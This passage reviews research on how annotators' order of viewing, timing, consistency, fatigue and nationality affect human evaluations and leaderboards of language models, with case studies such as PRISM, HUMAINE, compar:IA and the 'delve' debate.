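In a pairwise comparison, an annotator has to read one answer first. The order could help the first answer, which sets the standard, or the second, which is fresher in memory. Randomising the order prevents this effect from favouring any model.

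*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time. Three language models chose it more often, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so over 60% of the time. The human figure suggests that people have no overall preference for either position only if the researchers shuffled the answers before people voted, and the paper does not make clear when they did so. Shuffling the answers after the vote would bring the figure close to 50% whichever position people preferred.

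Evidence about how annotators' judgements are affected by what they saw just before is no stronger. Nahar and colleagues showed their 32 comments in random order and found no significant effect of that order. This makes a steady drift in judgements over the session less likely, but a very weak comment could still have made the next one look better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) separates its questions about participants' beliefs from a later conversation with an AI, because surveys have shown that earlier questions can affect later responses. It does not measure whether this happened among its own participants.

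The effect of having already judged an answer can also be mistaken for the effect of a label. In *Revealing the source*, the same people rated answers to emotional problems twice, first without knowing who had written them and then with the authors revealed. ChatGPT's answers scored significantly higher than the humans' for authenticity in the first round, but the humans' answers scored higher in the second. Because the order was the same for everyone, the change could come from the labels, from reading the answers again or from both. Having another group rate the unlabelled answers twice would have separated these causes.

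### How the test affects measured persuasiveness

*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) measured how persuasive arguments seem to readers, rather than whether they change anyone's mind. Three older models, including GPT-3.5, replied to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions and mark the replies that change their minds. Crowd workers compared the models' replies with successful human replies to the same posts, and judged the model's reply more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of cases.

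The human replies had already changed the posters' minds, while no poster saw the models' replies. The 83% therefore measures what seems persuasive to a bystander. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with a phrase such as "I understand your perspective", but successful human replies seldom did. That sympathetic tone may have impressed the crowd workers, though the replies also differed in other ways.

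*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine automated tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models. In some tests, a model wrote a single argument that a judge scored. In others, the model tried to change a simulated person's opinion, get them to donate money or convince them of a falsehood.

Seven models came first in at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between two tests' rankings of the models was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the five most advanced models, it was zero. Correcting for random error raised the overall average only to 0.29, so the tests were mostly measuring different things.

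The kind of task seems to matter more than the method of scoring. The five tests of honest persuasion agreed fairly well with one another (0.56), while the three tests of manipulation did not agree with these or with one another. With only eight tests to compare, the pattern was no longer statistically significant after correction for the 18 groupings the researchers tried.

Refusals explain some of the disagreement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low when asked to argue for a false claim because it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models.

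None of these tests used people as the audience, and in seven of them GPT-4.1 mini played the person being persuaded. Tests with human participants might not conflict to the same extent. But many automated tests take their tasks and measures of success from human studies, so a model that persuades people in one experiment may not do so in another.

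## The day, the hour and the annotator's own consistency

Researchers who repeat an evaluation on another day may get a different result, even if the outputs and the question stay the same. Different people may have taken part, or the same people may have judged differently.

Suppose newcomers rate an answer 4.2 out of 5 on average, and experienced annotators rate it 3.4. If three quarters of the morning's annotators are newcomers, the average rating is 4.0. If only half of the evening's annotators are newcomers, the average is 3.8, although nobody has changed their mind. This change, caused by a different mix of people, is called a composition effect. To find out whether individuals' judgements have changed, researchers have to ask the same people to judge the same outputs again, which few studies do.

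### One task on three days

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) is an early warning about repeated evaluations. It dates from the time of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose stories often strayed from their subject. Karpinska and her colleagues took 200 writing prompts from a Reddit forum, each with a story by a forum member, and cut the stories to at most 150 words. They paid workers $0.20 to rate a story from 1 to 5 on four properties. Three workers rated each story. The workers all lived in English-speaking countries and had completed at least 1,000 approved tasks.

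The researchers ran this task on three days, with new workers each time. Another group rated stories that GPT-2 wrote for the same prompts.

| | Human stories, day 1 | Human stories, day 2 | Human stories, day 3 | GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 4.00 | 3.86 | 3.98 | 3.94 |
| Coherence | 4.11 | 3.92 | 4.05 | 3.82 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.46 | 3.44 |
| Likability | 3.37 | 3.73 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
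| Krippendorff's alpha, grammar | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, relevance | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

How good GPT-2 looks compared with human writers depends on the day the ratings were collected. Workers on day 1 rated the human stories 0.27 points more relevant than GPT-2's, but on day 3 the gap was only 0.02 points. Karpinska and colleagues' figures show lower ratings on day 2 only for grammar and coherence, and likability was highest that day, although they write that all ratings were lower.

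The day itself may not have caused these differences. Each day had new workers, so the experiment compares three different groups of people. It also can't show whether judgements differ between mornings and evenings or between weekdays and weekends, because the researchers launched every task on a weekday between 11:00 and 11:30 Pacific time to rule out such effects.

If the 600 ratings collected each day were independent, the standard error of a daily average would be about 0.05, and chance would rarely produce a drop of 0.25 points in relevance. But a few workers rated more than half of the stories. A single worker who rated 100 stories in a day and was 1.5 points stricter than everyone else would lower that day's average by 0.25 points.

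Careless work is another possible cause. Amazon's records overstated how long workers spent on a task, because many accepted several tasks at once and did them in turn. The researchers instead measured the time between one submission and the next. One worker averaged 360 seconds per story by Amazon's count, but a median of 13 seconds by theirs. Removing everyone with a median below 40 seconds eliminated about 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. On day 2, removing these workers raised the coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, a larger difference than between any two of the three days.

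### Workers from other countries

Karpinska and colleagues also ran the task with equally qualified workers from countries where English is not the main language. These workers rated the human-written stories 3.45 for coherence, compared with 3.92 to 4.11 on the three earlier days, and also rated relevance lower. Even the smallest of these gaps in coherence is more than twice the largest difference between days, so chance variation in which workers took part is a less likely explanation here.

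The researchers recommend restricting tasks on English text to English-speaking countries, but they did not test the workers' English and ran this version only once. The launch time may also have mattered, because late morning on the Pacific coast is around midnight in India, a major source of Mechanical Turk workers. The workers' country and local hour may therefore have changed together.

### Two stories side by side

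Workers and three English teachers distinguished human stories from GPT-2's much better when they rated one of each for the same prompt than when they rated the two kinds separately. In the separate ratings, the teachers rated all 200 human stories first and GPT-2's a week later. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for human stories than for GPT-2's.

| | Separate groups of workers, range over three days | Same workers, side by side | Teachers, a week apart |
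|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Relevance | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Likability | −0.05 to 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

When the same person rates both stories, their strictness lowers both scores and so doesn't affect the difference between them. Seeing a coherent story also seems to have changed how workers used the scale, because GPT-2's relevance score fell from 3.44 to 2.70. The workers still disagreed a great deal, with alphas between −0.04 and 0.20, so the side-by-side format improved the averages without making individual ratings reliable.

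The teachers had not seen the stories together, but they had plenty of practice. They reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the scale, while most Mechanical Turk workers rated only one or two. The teachers rated GPT-2's stories last and might have grown stricter over the week, but the scores they gave for grammar rose slightly, from 4.50 to 4.56, which is evidence against this. Three certified teachers hired on Upwork gave similar results.

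The exact scores are of historical interest, since Mechanical Turk has closed and current models write far better stories. Having the same person judge all the outputs being compared is still an advantage.

### Who takes part at different times

Most of the evidence on who takes part at which hour also comes from Mechanical Turk, and it suggests modest differences. *Intertemporal Differences Among MTurk Workers* found that the demographic mix hardly varied between days of the week, but varied more between times of day and between people who joined a study early and those who joined late. The researchers considered these differences small but important.

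*A Study of daily sample composition on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2014) describes a survey that researchers posted at about 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. for a week, with 50 places each time. They compared respondents' country, age, income, gender and education. Only gender differed significantly between days (p = 0.03), with men making up 36% of respondents on Saturday and 57% on Thursday. No characteristic differed significantly between morning and evening.

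Even the result for gender may be a coincidence. Ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 if there were no real differences. But the study could also have missed real differences, because each posting yielded only 31 to 42 usable responses. Age could be one of them, since 44.5% of evening respondents were aged 26 to 35, compared with 32.4% of morning respondents.

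Differences in personality may be harder to notice. *Time of Day Selection Bias on Online Platforms*, a conference abstract by Fordsham, Litman and Robinson (2017), reports that morning and evening participants differed in anxiety, procrastination and several other traits, but does not give the size of these differences. By contrast, the measured characteristics of the 650 workers in *Do mturkers collude in interactive online experiments?* did not differ over three days in January 2022.

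A different mix of participants does not necessarily change the results. In another Mechanical Turk experiment, researchers recruited 2,336 people in sessions that started every three or six hours, day and night. Participants at night and on weekends had less experience with online studies. Night participants were also less conscientious, and weekend participants less reflective. Yet time of day and day of the week made no detectable difference to how participants shared money, punished unfairness or chose between a small reward now and a larger one later.

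Those decisions have little in common with judging a model's output. A less reflective group could share money the way other people do but still miss more factual errors in a confident answer. To test this, a study would need to give the same outputs, containing known errors, to annotators recruited at different hours.

Adjusting for age or gender may not remove such differences, because the people available for an annotation task at a given hour may differ from others of the same age and gender. *The Daily Lives of Crowdsourced U.S. Respondents* compares how people on Mechanical Turk and Prolific spend their time with how respondents to a national survey spend theirs. Even after adjustment for demographics, the online respondents did less housework and care work, travelled less and spent more time at home and alone.

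On Arena, a new model's first votes come from whoever is visiting the site that week. Visitors with unusual tastes could skew its early rating, for example if the release attracted many programmers who preferred its style. Unusually strict visitors would not lower its rating, because they also judge its opponents strictly.

### The same choice three days later

A few studies have measured how much people agree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, but only one used personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

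Participants preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Some participants may also have remembered their first choices, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

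A simple model helps to interpret the 68%. Suppose that each person has a favourite in every pair and picks it with probability p on each occasion, independently of the last time. Leaving ties aside, the probability of making the same choice twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8, so people who repeat their choice 68% of the time could be choosing their favourite 80% of the time. A reward model that always predicted each person's favourite would then be right about only 80% of their choices, and no amount of training could raise that accuracy.

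Random inconsistency makes models look closer than they are, but it does not reverse their ranking. If 70% of people favour model A, and everyone picks their favourite 80% of the time, A wins 62% of the votes (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). On Arena's scale, its lead shrinks from 147 points to 85.

Expertise does not remove this inconsistency. Karpinska and colleagues had two of their teachers re-rate the stories on which they had disagreed most. In about 20% of cases, one of the teachers contradicted their own earlier rating. The rate is probably lower for ordinary stories, since these were the most disputed.

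Language models are also inconsistent judges. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a benchmark for chatbots, but gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the 68% for people, because three verdicts are less likely to match than two.

### One greeting, three scores

Some inconsistent judgements may not express a preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times often had little relation to each other. Many people seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people care about the subject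 but form a preference only when asked, so it depends on what comes to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM data set for cases where one person had rated responses to nearly the same prompt twice. They found 683 pairs, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. This is a poor measure of inconsistency because only 65 of the 136 pairs contained identical responses. In the other 71, the responses may have differed in quality.

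The researchers then narrowed the set to 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a correct explanation about burying a geocache at 89 and then at 15. These cases can't be used to estimate a rate of inconsistency either, because the researchers had selected cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points.

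Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. The second group included a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored 87 and then 54. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind.

The classification is partly circular because the researchers treated large differences on generic content as a sign of a non-attitude, so it is unsurprising that all the inconsistent ratings of greetings ended up in that group. PRISM's participants also scored several models' opening responses together, and a greeting may deserve a lower score beside a warmer one. The experiment with GPT-2's stories shows how much a rating can depend on the other texts judged with it.

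Inattention is a simpler explanation for many of these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that annotators who pass attention checks are also inconsistent, and that the inconsistency varies with the content and wording of the prompt. This makes inattention an incomplete explanation, although someone can pass an occasional check and still rate a greeting without thinking.

They also argue that inconsistency can shift judgements in one direction. In PluriHarms, a data set in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings that were on average 13.2 points lower than those of the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come partly from how people use the scale. Someone who scores every dangerous prompt at 100 will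 appear both severe and perfectly consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary.

Inconsistent answers can still be useful for training. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a reward model can reasonably learn. They object to treating all inconsistency this way, because a person with no preference gives the model nothing to learn, and a choice that changes with wording or order can teach it the wrong thing.

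### Tiredness and changing standards

Annotators' concentration and mood may also change as they work. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) summarises earlier research linking fatigue and distraction to annotators' performance, and negative moods to poorer working memory and comprehension.

Changes in an annotator's performance are easiest to see in tasks with correct answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines data from people who each labelled 200 images. One person was nearly perfect for about the first 120 images, then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers picked these people because their accuracy changed, so the examples don't show how common such changes are. Average accuracy was 94.9%.

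In longer projects, agreement between annotators is often the only evidence researchers have. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, which corrects for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them also gave the same label several times in a row more often, which could mean that they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

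Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. The delay may not have caused the disagreement, because the later batches, where the gaps were longer, also coincided with deadlines and tests at the university. The average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the last. Students who labelled the same tweets at the same time might also have discussed them, although the software hid their labels from one another.

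Working too fast does not seem to explain the decline in agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most after their speed had levelled off. Tweets with more words were no harder to agree on. But agreement alone cannot show which student changed, or whether any of them became less accurate.

Hidden repeats measure each annotator's consistency more directly. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked whether rhetorical contrasts in research papers were annoying. On 80 repeated items, one gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The second person marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so gradual fatigue is an unlikely explanation. However,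 the first batch had been analysed before the second began, and knowing the results may have changed the annotator's standard.

### Could distress change what annotators reward?

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that difficult working conditions can shift annotators' preferences in a shared direction. Annotators under sustained stress might favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and delay practical advice. This hypothesis is untested. The evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent or abusive material, and by the paper's own account there is little direct evidence about people who compare model outputs.

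Workers who compare outputs could be distressed because they also do safety labelling and carry the strain over, or because the conversations they compare concern abuse or self-harm.

If a fraction f of judgements comes from annotators under strain, and strain raises their probability of choosing a comforting reply by δ, the overall probability becomes

p = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the probability without strain. In one of the paper's illustrations, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, so an even choice becomes 53 to 47. RLHF could magnify this shift like any other mild preference. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the comforting reply's share would rise from half to about 77%.

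Annotators who share an employer and working conditions would also provide less independent information. The paper estimates this loss with a standard formula for groups of size n, whose members' answers have a correlation of ρ:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of annotators by D gives the equivalent number of independent annotators. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, D is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation of 0.1 is another assumption, since nobody has measured it for this kind of work.

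The paper predicts that annotators' preference for validating replies should grow with their total exposure to distressing material. Checking this requires companies' records of who judged what and when. The paper's other four predictions concern finished models, for example that their extra warmth should appear mainly in replies to people in distress. These are weaker tests, because a company that had deliberately trained its model to comfort such people would produce the same pattern.

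Companies could start by checking whether annotators' choices drift within a session or after a run of distressing prompts. They would have to compare choices made with similar topics, models and instructions, because differences in any of these could also cause drift. Drift that followed exposure and remained in these comparisons would support the hypothesis, while stable choices would weaken it.

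A randomised experiment would separate the effect of strain from the effect of the type of prompt. Annotators could judge some pairs of replies, work for an hour on either neutral or distressing material of a kind they already handle, and then judge more pairs from the same set. If strain shifted choices by 15 percentage points, about 170 independent judgements in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect the diluted 3-point shift by comparing mixed data with unaffected data, researchers would need about 4,300 judgements of each kind.

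## Where annotators live and who they are

A ranking of models can depend on which countries the annotators come from, even if every annotator judges carefully and consistently. Suppose people in country X choose model A over model B 60% of the time, and people in country Y do so 42% of the time. If 70% of the votes come from X and 30% from Y, A wins 54.6% of them (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 42). If those shares are reversed and everyone's preferences stay the same, A wins only 47.4%. On Arena's scale, A goes from 32 points ahead of B to 18 points behind.

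This is another composition effect. B overtakes A when X's share of the votes drops below about 44%, so new visitors from Y could change the leaderboard's ranking without either model improving. Few researchers have asked people in several countries to judge the same outputs, so how much countries really differ is harder to establish.

### How location can affect a judgement

Someone who reads English as a second language may miss an awkward phrase or misjudge an answer's tone. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) reports an experiment in which annotators' first language significantly affected how they labelled hate speech. In the 2021 study of human and GPT-2 stories, workers from countries where English is not the main language gave lower scores for coherence, though the researchers did not test their English.

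Location can also change the answers that people receive. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) cites a test by Fleisig and colleagues of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are no longer the newest models. The models' answers showed 9% more comprehension failures and 25% more demeaning content when the prompts were in non-standard varieties of English. Annotators who write their own prompts in such a variety may rate a model lower because it gave them worse answers.

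People can also disagree about an answer without having misread anything, because they expect different things from a good one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would want a secular one.

The subjects people ask about vary too, and models have different strengths. If people in one country mostly ask for help with code and people in another mostly ask about relationships, their rankings of the models may differ even if they would all agree about every answer.

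Annotators from a country rarely represent its whole population. People in India who do paid annotation in English are probably more educated and more used to computers than most Indians. An apparent difference between countries may therefore come from recruiting students in one and professional contractors in another.

### PRISM: participants from 75 countries

The PRISM data set covers more countries than most collections of human preferences. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models replied to the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated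 each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Some models ranked differently in particular regions than they did overall. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa.

Some of these shifts are probably due to chance. Kirk and colleagues highlighted the largest moves among 21 models, and the largest of many noisy differences usually overstates the true difference. The samples were also small, with 300 participants each from the UK and the United States and about 900 from the rest of the world. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random from the whole data set, those participants' preferences were spread fairly evenly among the top ten models, so a group of that size could easily rank the models in an unusual order by chance.

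Differences in subject matter could explain another part. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. But people from different backgrounds asked many of the same questions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. The researchers found that people still disagreed about answers when the prompts were the same.

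PRISM's participants were all English speakers, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer data set on values, criticises PRISM for its heavy Western tilt. PRISM can show that English-speaking online workers from different regions rank models differently, but these workers may not be typical of their countries.

Kirk and colleagues also used the British and American samples to simulate a small group choosing one model for a whole population. They drew groups of between 10 and 100 people, found the model each group rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited other participants. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others liked less. In the United States, groups of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative groups of 100.

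Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but they left non-white participants worse off. A developer who judged a sample only by average satisfaction could therefore conclude that leaving minorities out was better.

When American participants saw the most popular model beside three others picked at random, they rated it highest only 45% of the time. If all the models had been equally popular, the figure would have been 25%.

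### Age, politics and ethnicity in two countries

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, studied many more people but only in the United States and the UK. In their project, HUMAINE, 23,404 participants each talked to two unnamed models at once. Participants chose their own subject and sent at least three messages, each to both models. They then picked the better model or declared a tie on each of four qualities and overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among the 28 models.

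The researchers recruited 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and used census figures to adjust the overall ranking. To measure disagreement, they compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank. The difference averaged 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among British people of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the UK.

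Rank differences can make small disagreements look large. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in strength could move a model several places. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model if spread evenly over the 28 models. That gives a standard error of around 4 percentage points for a model's win rate within one group, or 25 to 30 points on Arena's scale. Petrova and colleagues reduced the noise by pooling information across groups. The remaining noise should have affected age, politics and ethnicity about equally, so it doesn't explain why age mattered most.

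HUMAINE does not show how much American and British preferences differ. The researchers recruited by country, but their statistical model estimates effects only for age, ethnicity and politics. The five-place gap between older Americans and older Britons hints at a difference, but it comes from one language model, which the researchers chose to illustrate the effect of age. Both countries are also wealthy and mostly English-speaking, so a small difference between them would be weak evidence about annotators in India or Nigeria.

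The study may also have missed some differences between groups. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. If ordinary conversations rarely show how models differ on ethical questions, they can't show how groups of people differ on those questions either.

All three authors work for Prolific, which sells researchers access to participants and so benefits from a finding that leaderboards with self-selected voters miss differences between groups. They have published the data and code, so others can check the result. But the participants were all Prolific members, and matching their ages to the census does not make the older members typical of older people, many of whom would never join such a site.

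### The same prompts in five countries

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, designed a survey to bring out differences in values. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts in a language of their country, with four responses to each. The researchers prepared two responses that represented opposing values and a third that balanced them. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3. Most prompts contrasted either secular with traditional values, or self-expression with economic and physical security.

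In all five countries, most people's preferences lay near the middle, but a substantial share favoured each combination of values, so a person's country was a poor predictor of which response they would choose. The models varied much less than the people did. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of participants had preferences within the range the models covered.

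Some of the variation between people must come from inconsistent choices. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two contrasts, so a person's score on either contrast would be based on about seven choices. Traditional responses counted as 0, balanced ones as 0.5 and secular ones as 1. Someone who picked among them at random seven times would average below 0.35 or above 0.65 about a quarter of the time, so some participants who appear traditional or secular may have no settled preference.

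The survey also offered a clear choice between values, which models rarely do when developers ask them for several answers to the same prompt. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included at least one with traditional values, and 30% included at least one that emphasised security. If all the answers reflect the same values, annotators in India and France will seem to agree because they cannot express a different preference.

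Zhang and colleagues raised these figures to 60% and 53% by asking a model to write four responses together and to make them represent diverse values. They used the same approach to collect Community Alignment, a public set of 233,319 comparisons from the five countries. *PLURAL* has since used 53,988 examples from the dataset's Indian participants and 32,648 from its Brazilian participants in experiments on adapting models to those countries.

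### A leaderboard for French speakers

The French government runs its own version of Arena, compar:IA, where voting works in much the same way. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site collected more than 250,000 votes and 600,000 prompts from over 300,000 visitors between October 2024 and February 2026. About 89% of the prompts are in French, compared with 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, an earlier data set from the makers of Chatbot Arena.

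A ranking by French speakers could be useful, since Moondra and colleagues found that models' scores spread further apart when each language has its own ranking. Although most prompts are in French, most voters may not be in France, because people in Belgium, Canada and Senegal also speak French. The site requires no account and does not record voters' age, education, profession or location. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot describe their voters or reweight the votes to match a population.

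The site's volunteers tend to be people who already take an interest in AI or digital tools, and schools and universities use the site heavily. Science and education account for nearly a third of the prompts. Professional work is probably underrepresented, because the project publishes the prompts and people are reluctant to submit confidential ones. Because of the site's publicity, people may also ask more questions about French language and culture than they would in everyday use.

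Pix, a national service that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added compar:IA to its course on AI. The project expects the course to bring more than 1.5 million students to the site in 2026, five times the number of visitors in the site's first 16 months. If students prefer different models from earlier visitors, this composition effect could change the ranking a great deal, and nobody could tell from the votes whether the models or the voters had changed.

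### American and Chinese views of the same images

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared five American and five mainland Chinese annotators. Each annotator viewed 626 AI-generated images of food, clothing and buildings and answered a question about each on a five-point scale. The researchers looked for questions on which the two cultures might differ. For example, many Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while many people in China associate it with reliable fresh meals.

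Annotators agreed well with others from their own country. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for the American group and 0.74 for the Chinese group. However, the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12, and their averages for an image typically differed by 1.77 points. Both groups correctly recognised which culture the images came from, so they disagreed about how to judge the scenes rather than about what the scenes showed.

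The negative correlation makes the groups look more opposed than they were. Within kinds of image, such as Chinese food, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.39, so the groups agreed slightly about which images deserved higher ratings. The overall correlation was negative because the groups differed about whole categories. The researchers also selected many of the items to divide the groups, so the results do not show how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general. With only five annotators in each group, a few unusual people could also have strongly influenced the results.

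Even so, a researcher who had hired only the American annotators might have taken their alpha of 0.86 as a sign that anyone would give similar ratings.

Lee and colleagues also had six AI models rate the images. The models' ratings were closer on average to the Chinese ratings, mainly because the models seldom gave a 1 or a 2. On images that divided the groups, this put the models closer to whichever group gave higher ratings. Differences between human groups may also arise because one group uses the high end of the scale more.

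### Did annotators teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

The best-known claim about annotators' location concerns the word "delve", which ChatGPT became notorious for overusing. In a 2024 *Guardian* article that Ugwuanyi quotes, Alex Hern suggested that ChatGPT got the word from workers in Africa who helped train it. He wrote that "delve" was much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States.

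This explanation holds only if "delve" was unusually common where the annotators lived, they preferred answers containing it, and training magnified that preference. The third condition is plausible, but the evidence for the first two is weak.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve", that ChatGPT overused and that had become much more common in scientific abstracts. They searched the International Corpus of English, which contains samples from many countries, and found no variety of English in which these words were especially common. But most of the national samples contain only about a million words. Ugwuanyi found that before ChatGPT, "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words in a large collection of online news. At that rate, a national sample would contain one or two examples, too few to compare countries.

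In the news collection, the phrase was most common in several Asian countries, including Malaysia and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. This is evidence against the idea that "delve" is distinctively Nigerian. But Hern compared Nigerian business writing with British and American English, and Nigerians could use the word more than British and American writers do without Nigeria ranking near the top worldwide.

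Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer the overused words. They asked 201 participants in India to choose between pairs of scientific abstracts that ChatGPT had written with and without them. Overall, participants slightly favoured the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they chose the version without the words about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to associate "delve" with AI. If so, a test run after the word became famous could not show what annotators had preferred earlier.

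In a follow-up study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) recruited 400 people from the Global South, 90% of them in Africa. They first identified words, such as "nuanced" and "underscore", that Meta's Llama used much more after training on human preferences than before. Participants then compared abstracts containing many of these words with abstracts of similar length containing few, and chose the version with more of them 52.4% of the time.

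If that preference is real, RLHF with a penalty weight of 0.1 would raise the preference rate from 52.4% to about 72%. But the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Its main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but its reported p-value tests whether the preference rate differs from zero, not from 50%. The published figures imply a 95% interval of about 49% to 55%, which includes 50%, or no preference.

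The experiment also could not test the original claim, because the researchers had removed abstracts containing "delve" and other well-known AI words, and it had no comparison group in Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that location, dialect, age or the task itself could explain the result. Hurried annotators anywhere might treat an impressive word as a sign of quality, much as crowd workers do with length and a confident tone.

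A better test would show the same pairs of answers to people in Nigeria, India, Britain and the United States. Researchers would also need to know where the original ChatGPT's annotators lived and which answers they chose, but OpenAI has not published those records.

Repeating the claim as fact can harm people. Ugwuanyi argues that it treats African English as an oddity, and describes how Nigerians and others reacted when the investor Paul Graham said that "delve" in an email showed that ChatGPT had written it. They replied that they had learned such words at school and already faced suspicion of cheating. Ugwuanyi also notes that annotators usually have instructions to reward correctness and consistency, which may instead lead them to favour standard English over the variety they speak.

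### False locations

Comparisons between countries depend on accurate records of where annotators live. Workers can use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends internet traffic through a server elsewhere, to appear to be in a country with more or better-paid tasks. Kennedy and colleagues (2020) found that Mechanical Turk workers who disguised their location gave lower-quality answers. Records can also be wrong without deception. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found a few participants from countries they had not targeted, and mentioned outdated or incorrect Prolific profiles as a possible reason.

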